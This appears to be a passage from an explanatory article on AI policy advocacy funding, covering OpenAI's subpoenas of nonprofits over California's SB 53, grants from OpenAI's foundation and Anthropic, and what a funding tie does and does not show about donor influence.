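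The requests went well beyond funding, although a list of donors would have answered the question about Musk. The Decoder found that OpenAI wanted The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Calvin said OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode for documents about SB 53, which legislators were still amending. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards. But in a letter that same August, the company asked Governor Newsom to let compliance with other regimes count instead, a substantial request.

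The nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation. Even if OpenAI did not intend to intimidate anyone, a company can afford a legal dispute much more easily than a one-person charity can, and the next small group may hesitate to criticise OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". Encode kept sponsoring SB 53, which still passed.

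The same questions apply to OpenAI's funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company and plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the organisations that OpenAI subpoenaed, now manages $50 million from Anthropic for Bay Area charities. Anthropic committed the money in November 2026, more than a year after the subpoenas, so it cannot explain why the foundation criticised OpenAI. It would be relevant to anything the foundation says about Anthropic from now on.

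### What a funding tie shows

A funding tie shows that a donor had a possible motive and a means of applying pressure. Showing that the donor applied pressure requires further evidence, such as a grant agreement with policy conditions, a position that changed after a grant, or a grant that ended after an unwelcome report. Of the examples here, the New America case comes closest, though both sides denied the connection.

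Donors can also change a debate by paying people who already agree with them. This influence would not show in a group's positions, since the group would say the same things without the donor, only with fewer staff. Berger claimed something like this in 2024, when he wrote that without Open Philanthropy's grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". He was praising his own organisation, so the claim needs checking. But Coefficient has trained and paid hundreds of people, and his claim fits that fact better than any theory in which they take orders from Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, worries about the same effect on a larger scale, now that many of Anthropic's staff are rich.

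For this reason, the number of groups behind a demand can overstate how broad its support is. Five nonprofits that share a funder may hold their views sincerely, but four of them might not exist without that funder. Five trade associations with Apple, Google and Meta among their members are also weaker evidence of broad support than their number suggests. The Senate letter of September 2026 is stronger evidence than most because Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause signed it, and none of them depends on AI safety money.
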